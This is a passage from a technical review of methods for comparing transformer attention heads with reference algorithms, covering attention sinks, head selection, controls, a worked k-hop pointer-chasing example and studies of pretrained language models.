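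Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and found that 59.8% of their attention went to sinks. The share was 84% at layer 2, but between 35% and 39% at layers 0 and 13. Layer 2 would therefore get a worse raw score than layer 13 even if the heads in both layers divided the rest of their attention the same way.

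These percentages use different definitions. Adler and colleagues count only the first position. Oskin also counts the rest of the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any position that receives more than 5% of the passage's total attention. Oskin's definition works for passages of 2,048 tokens, but it would remove the entire input if the input were a list of 32 numbers. For short algorithmic inputs, the researcher needs a narrower rule and should choose it before looking at the scores, since the choice can reverse the result.

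One of Oskin's experiments suggests that it is usually fair to remove the sink. Spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off, at both layers tested. This makes sense if weight on a sink is a way of reading nothing. But it is useful to check the length of the value vector at the first position before removing the weight there, because that position is not always a sink. The parity program, for example, uses the weight there to count the 1s.

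Rescaling each row separately also gives too much influence to rows where almost all the attention goes to the sink. Suppose a head puts 0.98 on the sink and 0.02 on the correct position in one row, and 0.10 on the sink, 0.30 on the correct position and 0.60 elsewhere in another. Rescaled separately, the rows score 1 and 0.33, for an average of 0.67. Dividing the total correct weight across both rows by the total weight not on the sink gives 0.35. This second method gives little influence to rows with little attention outside the sink, and is usually the better choice. Vig and Belinkov's dependency score uses it. When they measured how widely each head spreads its attention, which requires rescaling each row, they left out words with more than 90% of their attention on the first token.

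It also helps to report how often a head is idle. In Oskin's census, the median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for 3.8% of the tokens, and a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22.6%. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to distrust good scores from such heads. In three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, removing a single head that attended strongly to the start marker barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

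Sinks vary too much between networks for a standard correction. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of attention, or 4.8% with an added gate that lets a head output nothing. In their own networks of about a million parameters, the gate did not have this effect. Changing only the training objective, however, removed almost all of the sink. A small network trained to sort or add may therefore have a much weaker sink than a language model, and the researcher has to measure it. Rizwan and colleagues do this by averaging the weight on the first position over *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and an input of *T* tokens:

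$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L H (T-1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,1}$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first can attend only to itself. They give 1/*T* as the approximate value for even attention, which is 0.006 for 160 tokens, and conclude that a value near 0.5 is about eighty times the even share. That ratio is considerably too high for a left-to-right network, where the second token can attend to only two positions, the third to three, and so on. The average of 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/160 is 0.029, so 0.5 is about 17 times the even share. Chance values for agreement scores must also account for which positions are visible. For attention mass, the chance value is the number of reference positions divided by the number of positions visible from that row, so the researcher has to calculate it for each row.

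### Combining heads and layers

Each score so far describes one head, but a network has dozens or hundreds, and only a few may perform the solver's reads. Suppose a layer has 12 heads, and one puts 0.90 of its weight on the reference positions while each of the others puts 0.10. The average is 0.17, which looks like a weak tendency across the layer even though one head matches closely and the other eleven attend mostly elsewhere.

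Averaging attention across heads can lose much of the signal, as Oskin's data show. Sixteen heads in Mistral-7B specialise in finding an earlier occurrence of the current word. Oskin used them to guess the model's next word by copying the word that followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a simple forecaster raised its agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. When Oskin instead used all 1,024 heads together to choose the occurrence, with attention sinks removed, the gain was 0.77 points on one half of the text and 0.38 on the other.

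Reporting the best head instead inflates the score. Suppose a model has 144 heads, as GPT-2 small does, and each head selects positions at random with a 20% chance of matching the reference on each row. Over 20 rows, a typical head matches 4 times. But if the heads are independent, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of them matches 9 or more times. The researcher would then report a hit rate of 45% or more for a head that selects positions at random. Taking the largest weight from any head for each pair of positions inflates the score even more, because almost every pair gets a high weight from at least one head.

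Researchers can avoid this by choosing heads on one set of inputs and scoring them on another. The lucky head would fall back to about 20% on the new inputs. Oskin chose the sixteen heads on half of the text and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen of the sixteen were the same both times, which is good evidence that these heads have a stable function. When the reference has several steps, the researcher can choose a head for each step this way and then average over the steps, so that heads specialised for one step are not missed.

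The same caution applies to everything else the researcher selects, including the layer, the value of *k* and the reference pattern. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write one program for each head, then matched every head with the best-fitting program in the whole collection. Mean IoU rose by 0.15 in GPT-2 small and by 0.39 in TinyLlama, which has 704 heads. They conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. This is plausible because many heads do similar things, but having more programs to choose from would raise the best score to some extent anyway. The same problem arises when a researcher compares a network with ten solvers and reports the closest.

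Even a well-chosen head in a pretrained language model may have a modest score. Oskin sorted attention into twelve kinds, such as attention to the previous word or to an earlier copy of the current word. In the median head, the main kind made up only 23% of non-sink attention. An attention mass of 0.25 could therefore be a strong result for such a head, if its attention to comparable positions is much lower.

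### Controls

Testing on fresh inputs guards against lucky matches, but not against a head that matches the reference for an uninteresting reason, since that head will match on the new inputs too. To guard against this, the researcher needs controls and has to run each one through the whole procedure, including the choice of heads.

An untrained network with the same design gives the score to expect when nothing has been learned. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, a classifier reading the attention of a randomly initialised GPT-2 already had an F1 of 47 to 50 out of 100 at picking out the *k* smallest numbers. (They average the F1 for numbers in the set and numbers outside it, so guessing gets a fair amount of credit.) A network trained on something else is a useful second control, because it can score higher than an untrained one without being able to do the task. A GPT-2 pretrained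 on ordinary text reached 62 when *k* was 7, although it never gave the right answer. Training on text had evidently made its attention depend to some extent on the size of numbers.

Comparing the score with scores from shuffled references tests whether the particular pairs matter. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025), which compares transformers with brain networks, shuffles graphs by rearranging their links at random while keeping the number of nodes, the density and the weights the same. It then expresses the real value as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations between that value and the mean of the shuffled values. For a reference pattern, the shuffle should also keep the number of reads in each row and never make a position read from a later one. With thousands of rows, even a trivial difference produces a large *z*-score, so the size of the difference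 matters more than the *z*-score.

A stricter shuffle gives each input the reference pattern of another input of the same length. This preserves any positional patterns that the references share. If a head scores as well against another input's reference as against the correct one, its match doesn't depend on the input's content. The test doesn't work for addition problems of the same length, because the digits of each column are always in the same positions and so every problem has the same reference pattern. The researcher would have to vary the length of the numbers, or insert padding, to distinguish a head that reads the digits in a particular column from one that always reads the third and seventh tokens.

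A purely positional pattern makes the point more directly. The researcher averages a head's attention over many inputs, which leaves only what depends on position, and scores this average against the references. Vig and Belinkov measured how far a head departs from its own average:

$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum |\alpha_{ij} - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2 \sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

where the bar marks the average over inputs. The result lies between 0, for a head that ignores content, and 1. The head with the best dependency score in GPT-2 small had a variability of 0.004, the lowest of all 144.

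Heads tend to favour nearby positions, and so do many solvers, so distance often produces false matches. Oskin corrects for this by dividing the attention on a position by the head's average attention at that distance. A position that follows an earlier copy of the current word gets 1.7 times the average, or 3.8 times if the word before that copy matches too. These ratios show a preference for repeated text that distance can't explain.

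Shen and colleagues found a case in which locality fully explained an apparent preference for errors. They trained their network on 30 × 30 mazes as well as Sudoku. In the mazes, the updates that receive the puzzle gave more attention to neighbouring cells where the current answer was wrong, but they also gave more attention to nearby cells in general. When the comparison was limited to the four adjacent cells, the preference for wrong ones disappeared. In Sudoku, the same comparison among the 20 related cells left a small preference for rule-breaking cells in the last two layers, so attention in Sudoku does seem to depend on errors.

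*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar matched comparison for written calculations. It pairs each earlier piece of text that a step depends on with another earlier piece that has no direct relation to the step. It then compares the effects of blocking each piece, but the same pairs can also be used to compare attention weights.

A head may also match because it attends strongly to certain tokens wherever they occur. In a sorting network, a head that always attends to small numbers will often pick the correct next number early in the output. Adler and colleagues' averages of the attention from one token type to another across a whole corpus provide a baseline for this. The baseline can be too strict, because it also predicts some genuine steps well. For example, some solvers look for an earlier copy of the current token, and a head that does this always attends from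 a token type to the same type.

These controls set the bottom of the scale, and a compiled network sets the top. Its attention mass and top-1 hit rate should both be 1. However, if the program reads two positions equally, Sanford and colleagues' inner product is only 0.5 even on the compiled network, so 0.45 on a trained network would be close to the maximum. The researcher can also use the compiled network to test the treatment of sinks, by adding a dummy position and moving half of the weight in every row of attention to it before scoring. Removing that position and rescaling the rows should return the scores to their original values.

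## Worked example: a transformer that follows chains of pointers

The matrix inner product comes from a study in which Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers to follow chains of pointers through a string of letters. The task is exactly defined, and at least two algorithms solve it correctly while reading different positions. Sanford and colleagues compared every attention head with every partial solution, so they did not have to decide in advance which layer does which step.

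### The k-hop task

To make one hop, take the letter at the current position, find the last place where that letter occurred before, and move to the position just after it. If *X*ᵢ is the letter at position *i*, the hop leads to

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,p \le i : X_{p-1} = X_i\,\}$$

or to 0 if the letter has not occurred before. Repeating the hop *j* times gives findʲ(*i*). The *k*-hop task is to output, at every position, the letter at findᵏ(*i*). The pointers find¹, find² and so on are the partial solutions along the way.

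Sanford and colleagues give the string baebcabebdea as an example. Its last letter is the a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6 and is followed by b, so find¹(12) = 7 and the one-hop answer is b. The last b before position 7 is at position 4 and is followed by c, so find²(12) = 5 and the two-hop answer is c. The chain ends there because there is no earlier c.

Many language models have heads, called induction heads, that make a single hop of this kind. These heads help a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

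### Two solvers on an eight-step chain

A longer chain shows how two correct solvers can differ. In the string HIGHFGEFDECDBCABA, eight hops from the last A, at position 17, lead to positions 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the answer is I.

Suppose every position already stores a pointer to its first hop. In each layer, a one-step solver can then have every position read its first-hop position and copy the furthest pointer stored there. A doubling solver instead has every position read the position its own furthest pointer leads to, and copy the furthest pointer stored there. The table follows position 17 through three layers.

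| Layer | One-step solver reads | and then knows | Doubling solver reads | and then knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 (2 hops) | 16 | 14 (2 hops) |
| 2 | 16 | 12 (3 hops) | 14 | 10 (4 hops) |
| 3 | 16 | 10 (4 hops) | 10 | 2 (8 hops) |

The doubling solver gains two hops in layer 2 because layer 1 has also updated position 14, which already stores where two hops from it lead. It reaches the answer after three layers, while the one-step solver needs seven. For *k* hops, the doubling solver needs about log₂ *k* layers and the one-step solver about *k* − 1, plus the layers that find the first hops.

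When a perfect doubling network is compared layer by layer with the one-step solver, its attention mass on the reference positions is 1 in layer 1 and 0 in layers 2 and 3, although it makes no mistakes. If a match in any layer counts, the network gets a perfect score against a solver it does not use, because the one-step solver only ever reads find¹ and the network does that in layer 1.

The schedule matters even among one-step solvers. A one-step solver could also have position 17 follow the chain itself, reading 16, then 14, then 12. The doubling network's attention would match this version for the first two layers and diverge starting at the third.

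### Accuracy and depth

Each input consisted of a number *k* from 0 to 16, followed by 99 random letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter appearing twice in a row. The networks had two to six layers with four heads per layer and trained on 3.2 million newly generated strings. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, excluding positions where the chain runs out. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

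| Layers | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1** | 14 | 42 | 66 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 15 | 46 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **1.5** | 22 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **3.7** | 41 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **6.2** |

Sanford and colleagues also proved that a transformer with one head per layer can do the task with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Bold marks the cells with exactly that many layers. With one layer fewer, the error is between 14% and 41%.

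The paper describes this as a sharp transition at the depth given by the theorem, but that is true only when the number of hops is a power of two. By the formula, five layers should be enough for up to 15 hops, but the five-layer network's error rises steadily from 3.7% at 8 hops to 38% at 15. Plain doubling reaches exactly eight hops in five layers, so the trained networks seem to reach little further than plain doubling would.

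Doubling both the number of heads and the width (the length of the vector at each position) also improved accuracy about as much as adding a layer, though it added many more parameters. Extra heads can't replace depth indefinitely, at least in a network without MLP blocks. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention-only layer with *k* heads cannot make *k* + 1 hops.

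### Which heads read which pointers

The proof supplies a reference attention pattern. In layer 1, each position copies the letter just before it. In layer 2, each position attends to find¹, the latest position whose preceding letter matches the current letter. In layer 3, each position attends to find¹ again. That position now stores its own first hop, so reading it gives find². In layer 4, reading find² gives find⁴, and so on.

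For each head, Sanford and colleagues computed the inner product between its attention table and each of find¹ to find¹⁶, averaged over ten strings. For the six-layer network on the 16-hop task, the next table lists every head from layer 2 onwards that scored above 0.6 on at least one pointer.

| Layer | The proof's head reads | Best-matching pointers of the trained heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | find¹ | find¹ (0.92), find¹ (0.88) |
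| 3 | find¹ | find¹ (0.93), find¹ (0.93) |
| 4 | find² | find¹ (0.93), find² (0.90), find³ (0.79) |
| 5 | find⁴ | find¹ (0.93), find³ (0.90), find³ (0.89), find⁵ (0.81) |
| 6 | find⁸ | find⁷ (0.82), find⁸ (0.77), find⁵ (0.74), find⁹ (0.65) |

Later layers read further back, and the longest read roughly doubles from layer 4 to layer 5 and again from layer 5 to layer 6. This is strong evidence for some form of doubling, but the network doesn't follow the proof's schedule. No head has find⁴ as its best match, and the last layer reads four different pointers where the proof needs one. In a talk on this work, Sanford and colleagues said that training appears to find "the same solution" as the proof. A safer claim is that it finds a solution of the same kind, since 16 hops can be split into 7 and 9 as well as 8 and 8.

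The comparison also depends on separating what a layer reads from what it computes, because a reference pattern built from each step's output can make a good match look like a failure. Sanford and colleagues illustrate one head per layer, and those in layers 2 to 6 match find¹, find¹, find², find³ and find⁸. They compare these with the pointers that the proof's layers compute, which are find¹, find², find⁴, find⁸ and find¹⁶, and only the first agrees. But the proof's heads read one doubling behind those outputs (middle column of the table), and four of the five trained heads agree with these reads.

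When a network failed at the task, its later heads did not match any pointer well. The four-layer network got 61% of the answers wrong on 16 hops, and no head in its last layer scored above 0.32 on any pointer beyond find¹. On four hops, where the same network got only 1.5% wrong, all four heads in that layer scored between 0.77 and 0.93 on find¹, find² or find³. The weights and the distribution of strings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the number *k* at the start of the input.

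Some heads in the six-layer network also read different things depending on the number of hops, *k*. One head in the last layer reads find² when *k* is 4, find⁴ when *k* is 8 and find⁸ when *k* is 16. Averaging its attention over all values of *k* would blur the pattern and give the head a low score, even though it is very precise for each value.

When trained on little data, a network of the same size learned the one-step solver, at least for three hops. Sanford and colleagues trained a six-layer network on 1,000 strings and found heads that scored above 0.9 on find¹ in layers 4, 5 and 6. This is the relay pattern, and three such layers are enough for three hops. A four-layer network trained on as many strings had strong find¹ heads in only two layers and did much worse on three hops.

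### How far the evidence goes

Sanford and colleagues first looked at six heads on a single string, and they call that inspection "not conclusive" because it covers one model, one task and one input. Computing the inner products over ten strings and all values of *k* largely resolves the concern about a single input, but several other concerns remain.

The study reports no scores for untrained networks, shuffled references or heads that attend by position alone. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) warns that such positional heads can score highly on a common measure of induction. Here, their baseline can be calculated from how the strings were made. The strings use four letters with no immediate repeats, so the current letter matches the one two places back a third of the time, and find¹ is then the previous position. A head that always attends to the previous position should therefore score about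 0.33 on find¹. The four heads in layer 1 of the six-layer network scored between 0.32 and 0.34, and at least one of them attends to the previous position.

The same calculation makes the later heads more convincing, because the distance to find⁸ varies so much that no fixed offset could score more than about 0.06 on it. The head that scored 0.77 on find⁸ also scored no more than 0.07 on any other pointer, so it isn't just attending to a broad region far back in the string. Its score slightly understates the match, because about a quarter of the positions are too near the start to have a find⁸. The reference is empty there, but the head still has to attend to something, so a head that always put all its weight on one position could score at most about 0.86.

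The bigger gap is that Sanford and colleagues did not intervene on the network, so their results don't show which of these reads it uses. It may not need the last-layer head that reads find⁵. Going by the reads in the table, a position can hold the result of at most two hops after layer 3, five after layer 4 (3 + 2) and ten after layer 5 (5 + 5). A head that reads find⁵ in layer 6 could reach only 15 hops, one short of the 16 needed. Switching that head off would test whether the network needs it.

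The accuracy results are useful because they don't depend on attention. A solver that follows one pointer per layer, starting in layer 2, has made only five hops by layer 6. The six-layer network gets about 94% of the answers right at 16 hops, so it must be combining longer jumps or doing something else. The theorem shows that doubling is possible at this depth, and the attention scores show reads of about the right lengths. These three results are much stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone.

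However, the theory can't rule out the "something else". Sanford and colleagues prove that depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k*, but their proof assumes an unproven conjecture about parallel computing and covers only networks whose width times number of heads is small compared with *k*. In the six-layer network, that product is 512, while *k* is at most 16. Its width alone, 128, exceeds the length of the input. Sanford and colleagues acknowledge that a network this wide may memorise much of the string and do part of the computation in its MLP blocks, which would explain why the shallow networks do better than chance on tasks that should be too long for them.

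*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a result that needs no conjecture, though for a related task and for networks that write from left to right. The result applies only to networks so small that it has no bearing on the ones here. For an input of length *n* and a network of *L* layers, the product of heads, width and bits of precision can be at most *n* to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. With two layers, that is the 256th root of *n*.

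A proof that a network can represent doubling also does not show that training will find it. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a similar task in which the network also has to learn some links that are not in the input. They proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can learn a doubling solution in a simplified transformer if the data include short chains as well as long ones. In their experiments, a standard transformer learned to follow four-step chains when trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step chains, but failed when trained on four-step chains alone. Sanford and colleagues trained on a mixture of all values of *k*, which may partly explain why doubling appeared.

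Other networks trained on pointer tasks have learned different solutions. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes what the doubling construction would look like for two hops and reports that a trained network did not work that way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the weights of networks trained on two hops into elementary actions, such as "attend to the previous position", and removes those that don't affect accuracy. It reports two different mechanisms for the same task. On a one-hop task, three-layer networks could learn any of three mechanisms, depending on their random starting weights. Sanford and colleagues report one trained network for each combination of size and training data, so another six-layer network with different starting weights might divide the 16 hops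 differently.

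## Applying the test to pretrained language models

Sanford and colleagues trained their networks only on pointer chains and gave every letter its own token, and their six-layer network had 24 heads to examine. A pretrained language model has learned from general text. Nobody prescribed an algorithm for the task, so any algorithm the researcher picks for the comparison is a guess. A number or variable name may also take up several tokens. Pretrained models can have many more heads (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024), which makes it more likely that some head will match the algorithm's trace by chance.

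The biggest change is that a language model often writes out part of its work, which then becomes input to later passes. Some of the solver's steps therefore appear in the text, while others still happen inside a single pass. The researcher has to find out which earlier pieces of text each written step depends on and which attention heads carry information from them. The written steps suggest which solver to test, but the model may not actually rely on them.

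### Graphs of written steps

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* describes a way to build a reference for written steps using GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic that works from left to right. For 478 + 256, the method adds 4 and 2 and writes 6. It then adds 7 and 5 to get 12, so it corrects the 6 to a 7 and appends a 2, which gives 72. Finally, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, so it corrects the 2 to a 3 and appends a 4, which gives 734. A program carries out these steps and describes them in Indonesian.

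A program produces the text, so the researcher knows which spans (stretches of text) each step depends on. The last step depends on the 8, the 6 and the interim result 72. These dependencies form a graph whose nodes are the spans. The carry has no token when a network writes only the answer, but here it appears as a correction.

To compare a layer's attention with this graph, the paper averages the weights between two spans:

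$$w(u \to v) = \frac{1}{|u|\,|v|} \sum_{i \in v} \sum_{j \in u} \alpha_{ij}$$

*u* is the earlier span, *v* is the later one, and |*u*| and |*v*| are their lengths in tokens. Dividing by the length of *u* removes the advantage of long spans, but penalises a head that reads a multi-token number from its last token. If every token of *v* puts 0.6 of its attention on the last token of a three-token number, the link scores only 0.2. The formula also does not specify how to combine the heads of a layer.

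The next step is to block a link by setting the attention from *v* to *u* to zero in every layer, and to measure how much worse the network predicts the tokens of *v*. Suppose the network normally gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9. Blocking a span that the solver uses to compute the digit lowers this to 0.3, and blocking an unrelated span lowers it to 0.8. The losses, measured as drops in natural log probability, are 1.10 and 0.12. The contrast is the difference between them, 0.98. A positive contrast means that the network depends more on the span the solver uses than on the unrelated one.

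The paper reports results for the blocking test but no values for the averaged attention, so the averaging half of the method remains a proposal. The network is also an easy case because its training prescribed the algorithm. It is a GPT-2 with 86 million parameters, trained from random weights on 90,000 of the program's worked problems.

The contrast was already positive before the network could do much arithmetic. At that stage, the network depended on the right spans but still wrote wrong values. Accuracy later climbed from under 10% to about 60%, mainly because the network stopped making mistakes in small sums.

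An unrelated span only has to come before the step, so it may be further away than the related one, and part of the contrast between them could reflect distance. The formulas also use the tokens of *v* as the reading positions, but a left-to-right network predicts each token from the position before it. Blocking attention at the position of a one-token result would therefore not affect the prediction of that token. Anyone repeating the test would need to shift the reading positions back by one.

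Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) came closer to the pretrained case in *KisMATH*. They had OpenAI's o3 model write solutions to 1,671 mathematics problems and built a graph from each solution without knowing the procedure behind it. Their program extracts the mathematical expressions and works backwards from the answer to the question, linking expressions. It links two expressions if they are identical or share a part, so "4" links to a later "4 + 5".

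This takes little work, but it also links numbers that match by coincidence. For problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the graphs average 51 expressions and 567 links, more than a third of the links that the order of the text allows. A head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier expressions would therefore get a high score.

Saha and colleagues blocked 15 open-weight models from reading the expressions in the graph and measured the entropy of their predictions for the first token of the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0 when a model gives one token all the probability. On grade-school problems, it rose from 0.003 to 3.23 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it rose in all the other models too. The researchers did not score attention against these graphs, citing an earlier study that found aggregated attention to be an unreliable guide to what causes what.

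The models evidently read these expressions, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they follow the chain of steps. A written solution usually ends with the answer, and the graph includes that last expression because it matches the answer exactly. Hiding it would make a model uncertain even if the model only copied the last line.

Comparing the effect of hiding the expressions with that of hiding the surrounding words is more informative. On the grade-school problems, hiding the expressions changed the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, while hiding everything else changed it in only 10.3%. On the harder problems, most models showed no significant difference between the two. For those problems, a graph that contains only expressions probably omits much of what a model needs, such as the words that state which case applies.

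### Links that pass through intermediate text

The answer 734 depends on the 7 and the 5, but when a network writes the answer, its attention to those digits can be close to zero in every layer. It read them earlier, when it wrote the 12, and the interim results already contain everything it needs from them. An attention table records only direct reads, so it misses this dependence, and averaging the tables of all layers doesn't recover it. Indirect reads also happen within a single pass, when a head reads a value from a position that picked it up in an earlier layer, like the 8 at the plus sign.

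*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) measured how much this matters in conversations between users and AI agents that call software tools. The reference is a graph that links each message to the earlier messages it depends on. For example, an agent may say that travel insurance will cover a refund because it judged the customer eligible in an earlier message, which in turn relied on the customer's stated illness and a database record.

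The baseline, flat attribution, averages attention over all layers and heads and selects the messages that the final statement attends to most. Recursive tracing starts the same way, then repeats the step for each selected message that the model wrote. The trace stops at messages from the user or the system. For a tool's output, it follows a fixed link to the message that called the tool, because the model's attention did not produce that output.

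Tang and colleagues scored the links with F1. For statements that draw on several sources, flat attention averaged 23% and recursive tracing reached 52%. For chains that pass through intermediate messages, flat methods stayed under 35% and recursive tracing reached 70%. Flat methods did well when a statement depended directly on its source.

The scoring explains part of this gap. Flat attribution can return only links that start at the final statement. If the reference is a chain of four links, a flat method that makes no mistakes finds only one of them, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. Recall of the original sources is a fairer comparison, because a flat method could name those sources directly. In TauBench, the larger of the two sets of conversations, this recall rose from 18% to 87% on average for the two best ways of combining attention.

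Recursion finds many of these sources even without attention. When Tang and colleagues selected messages by similarity of meaning instead, recursion raised source recall on TauBench from 40% to 77%. But the F1 for links reached only 15%, compared with 53% to 55% for recursive tracing with averaged attention in two of the models. Attention therefore helps identify the path, but much of the gain in reaching the sources comes simply from following links backwards. The fixed links for tools account for a third to a half of the gain in F1.

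The reference graphs are less certain than a solver's trace because language models generated them and people checked only a sample. The TauBench conversations also came from GPT-4.1, whose attention is not public, so the attention scores show how another model processes the transcript. These scores can help find sources, but they are not evidence about the algorithm GPT-4.1 used. Tang and colleagues also had models trace text those same models had generated. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on TauBench rose from 32% with flat attention to 59% with recursion.

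A comparison with a solver should score the attention from each written step against what that step reads directly. Scoring attention from the final answer against all of the answer's ancestors would penalise a model for correctly using its written work.

### Finding the heads that follow a link

Computer code provides an exact reference for checking a pretrained model's attention, because a parser can determine where the program defines each variable. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) used short chains of assignments, such as a = 42; b = a; c = b, to study how Pythia-1.4B learns to follow variables. Pythia is a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. When asked for b, a model could look up a, the variable b refers to, or go straight to the value 42. They predicted that attention to the nearest link, here a, would develop first.

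Zhao and Du chose the head that attended most to the correct earlier item at the end of training (step 143,000), then examined the same head at steps 1,000 and 20,000. On English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", it attended to the previous item in the chain at all three steps. On code, this pattern formed later and remained weaker. By the end of training, the head also attended more to the first item in the English chains, which Zhao and Du interpret as a sign of following several links.

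Both English results have simpler explanations. The chains list their statements in order, so a head that always looked back a fixed distance could produce the same pattern, which might explain why the pattern is present by step 1,000. The first item is also near the start of the text, where attention sinks tend to form. Shuffling the statements would help distinguish these explanations. Because Zhao and Du chose the head at the end of training, they could have missed another head that served the same function earlier in training.

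They also tested larger models on real Python and JavaScript programs. For each head, they measured the attention mass from each use of a variable to its definition, and found high values in only a few heads. They then hid a variable name, switched off either the eight highest-scoring heads or eight random ones, and asked the model to restore the name. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

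| Model and language | All heads | Without top 8 | Without random 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

The heads that agree most with the reference matter more than random heads. But Qwen keeps over 95% of its score without them, so it must have other ways to find the right name.

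In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) started from the reasoning steps and looked for the attention heads responsible for each one. They gave five pretrained models problems made of facts and if-then rules, with worked examples in the prompt to demonstrate a procedure. At each step, the model has to decide which fact to use, whether it has enough facts, and which rule to apply. The models are least confident when making these decisions.

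For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ in a relevant detail, such as the content of a rule. They copied a head's output from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered one, and measured how much this restored the original choice. Copying the outputs of 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or the same proportion in the other models, restored nearly all of the model's preference for the right fact or rule. For the decision to stop selecting facts, it restored about 60% to 85% of the preference.

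These heads act at the position just before the model writes its choice. Other heads, which Nguyen and colleagues call reading heads, act earlier in the network, at the tokens of the facts and rules. A reference pattern describes attention from the decision back to the fact, but reading heads don't necessarily attend that way. Their contribution is also harder to isolate. Copying only the top reading heads usually restored much less, perhaps because several heads carry the same information. An agreement score for the single best head could therefore miss much of the reading.

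The order of the heads across layers did not match the order in which the models write the steps. The models write the chosen fact before the rule, but the heads that end the selection of facts are in later layers than the heads that select a rule. The heads that check a rule's conditions are in earlier layers than both. This is possible because the model makes each decision in a separate pass, so steps written later do not necessarily belong in later layers.

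Switching off about 3% of the heads, chosen for all three decisions together, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps on the synthetic problems to nearly zero. Switching off random heads from the same layers did much less damage. Phi-4's score fell to 41% on ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems on which Hou and colleagues also probed LLaMA's attention. However, setting a head's output to zero can disturb a network in other ways, and scores on general knowledge also fell.

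Nguyen and colleagues' experiments support claims about single decisions better than the claim that a model has adopted a particular search algorithm. The team found heads that respond to the order of steps in the worked examples, which reflects the search strategy being demonstrated, but the effect of these heads was smaller and less consistent across models and prompts. *A Implies B* examines a minimal logic problem in pretrained models of up to 27 billion parameters. This problem is even smaller, so the reference is simpler.

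### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows more than attention does, because it also includes what the network represents at each position. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often interpret, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". Its links measure how much one feature contributes to another on a particular prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had built such graphs, but they held the attention weights fixed, so the graphs didn't show which heads carried a link or why those heads attended where they did.

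Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added both kinds of information. For a link between features in neighbouring layers, they split the part that passes through attention into a contribution from each head, called its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(f_t^{\top} O_h V_h f_s\right) \alpha^{h}_{ts}$$

The source feature has strength *a*ₛ and direction *f*ₛ, and the target feature has strength *a*ₜ and direction *f*ₜ. The matrices *V*ₕ and *O*ₕ determine what the head carries from one position to the other, and α is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. If both strengths are 1, a head with a weight of 0.6 contributes only 0.06 when it carries little of the feature and the bracket is 0.1. A head with a weight of 0.1 and a bracket of 2 contributes 0.2. Ranking the heads by attention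 weight alone would put the first one higher, even though it contributes less.

Kamath and colleagues explain the attention weight by rewriting the query-key score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the position it might read. They tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Part of the score came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the earlier "Sally". When they suppressed this feature in the keys of the important heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also kept the attention of all the other heads fixed, suppressing the feature in fewer than half as many heads was enough, so other heads normally compensate.

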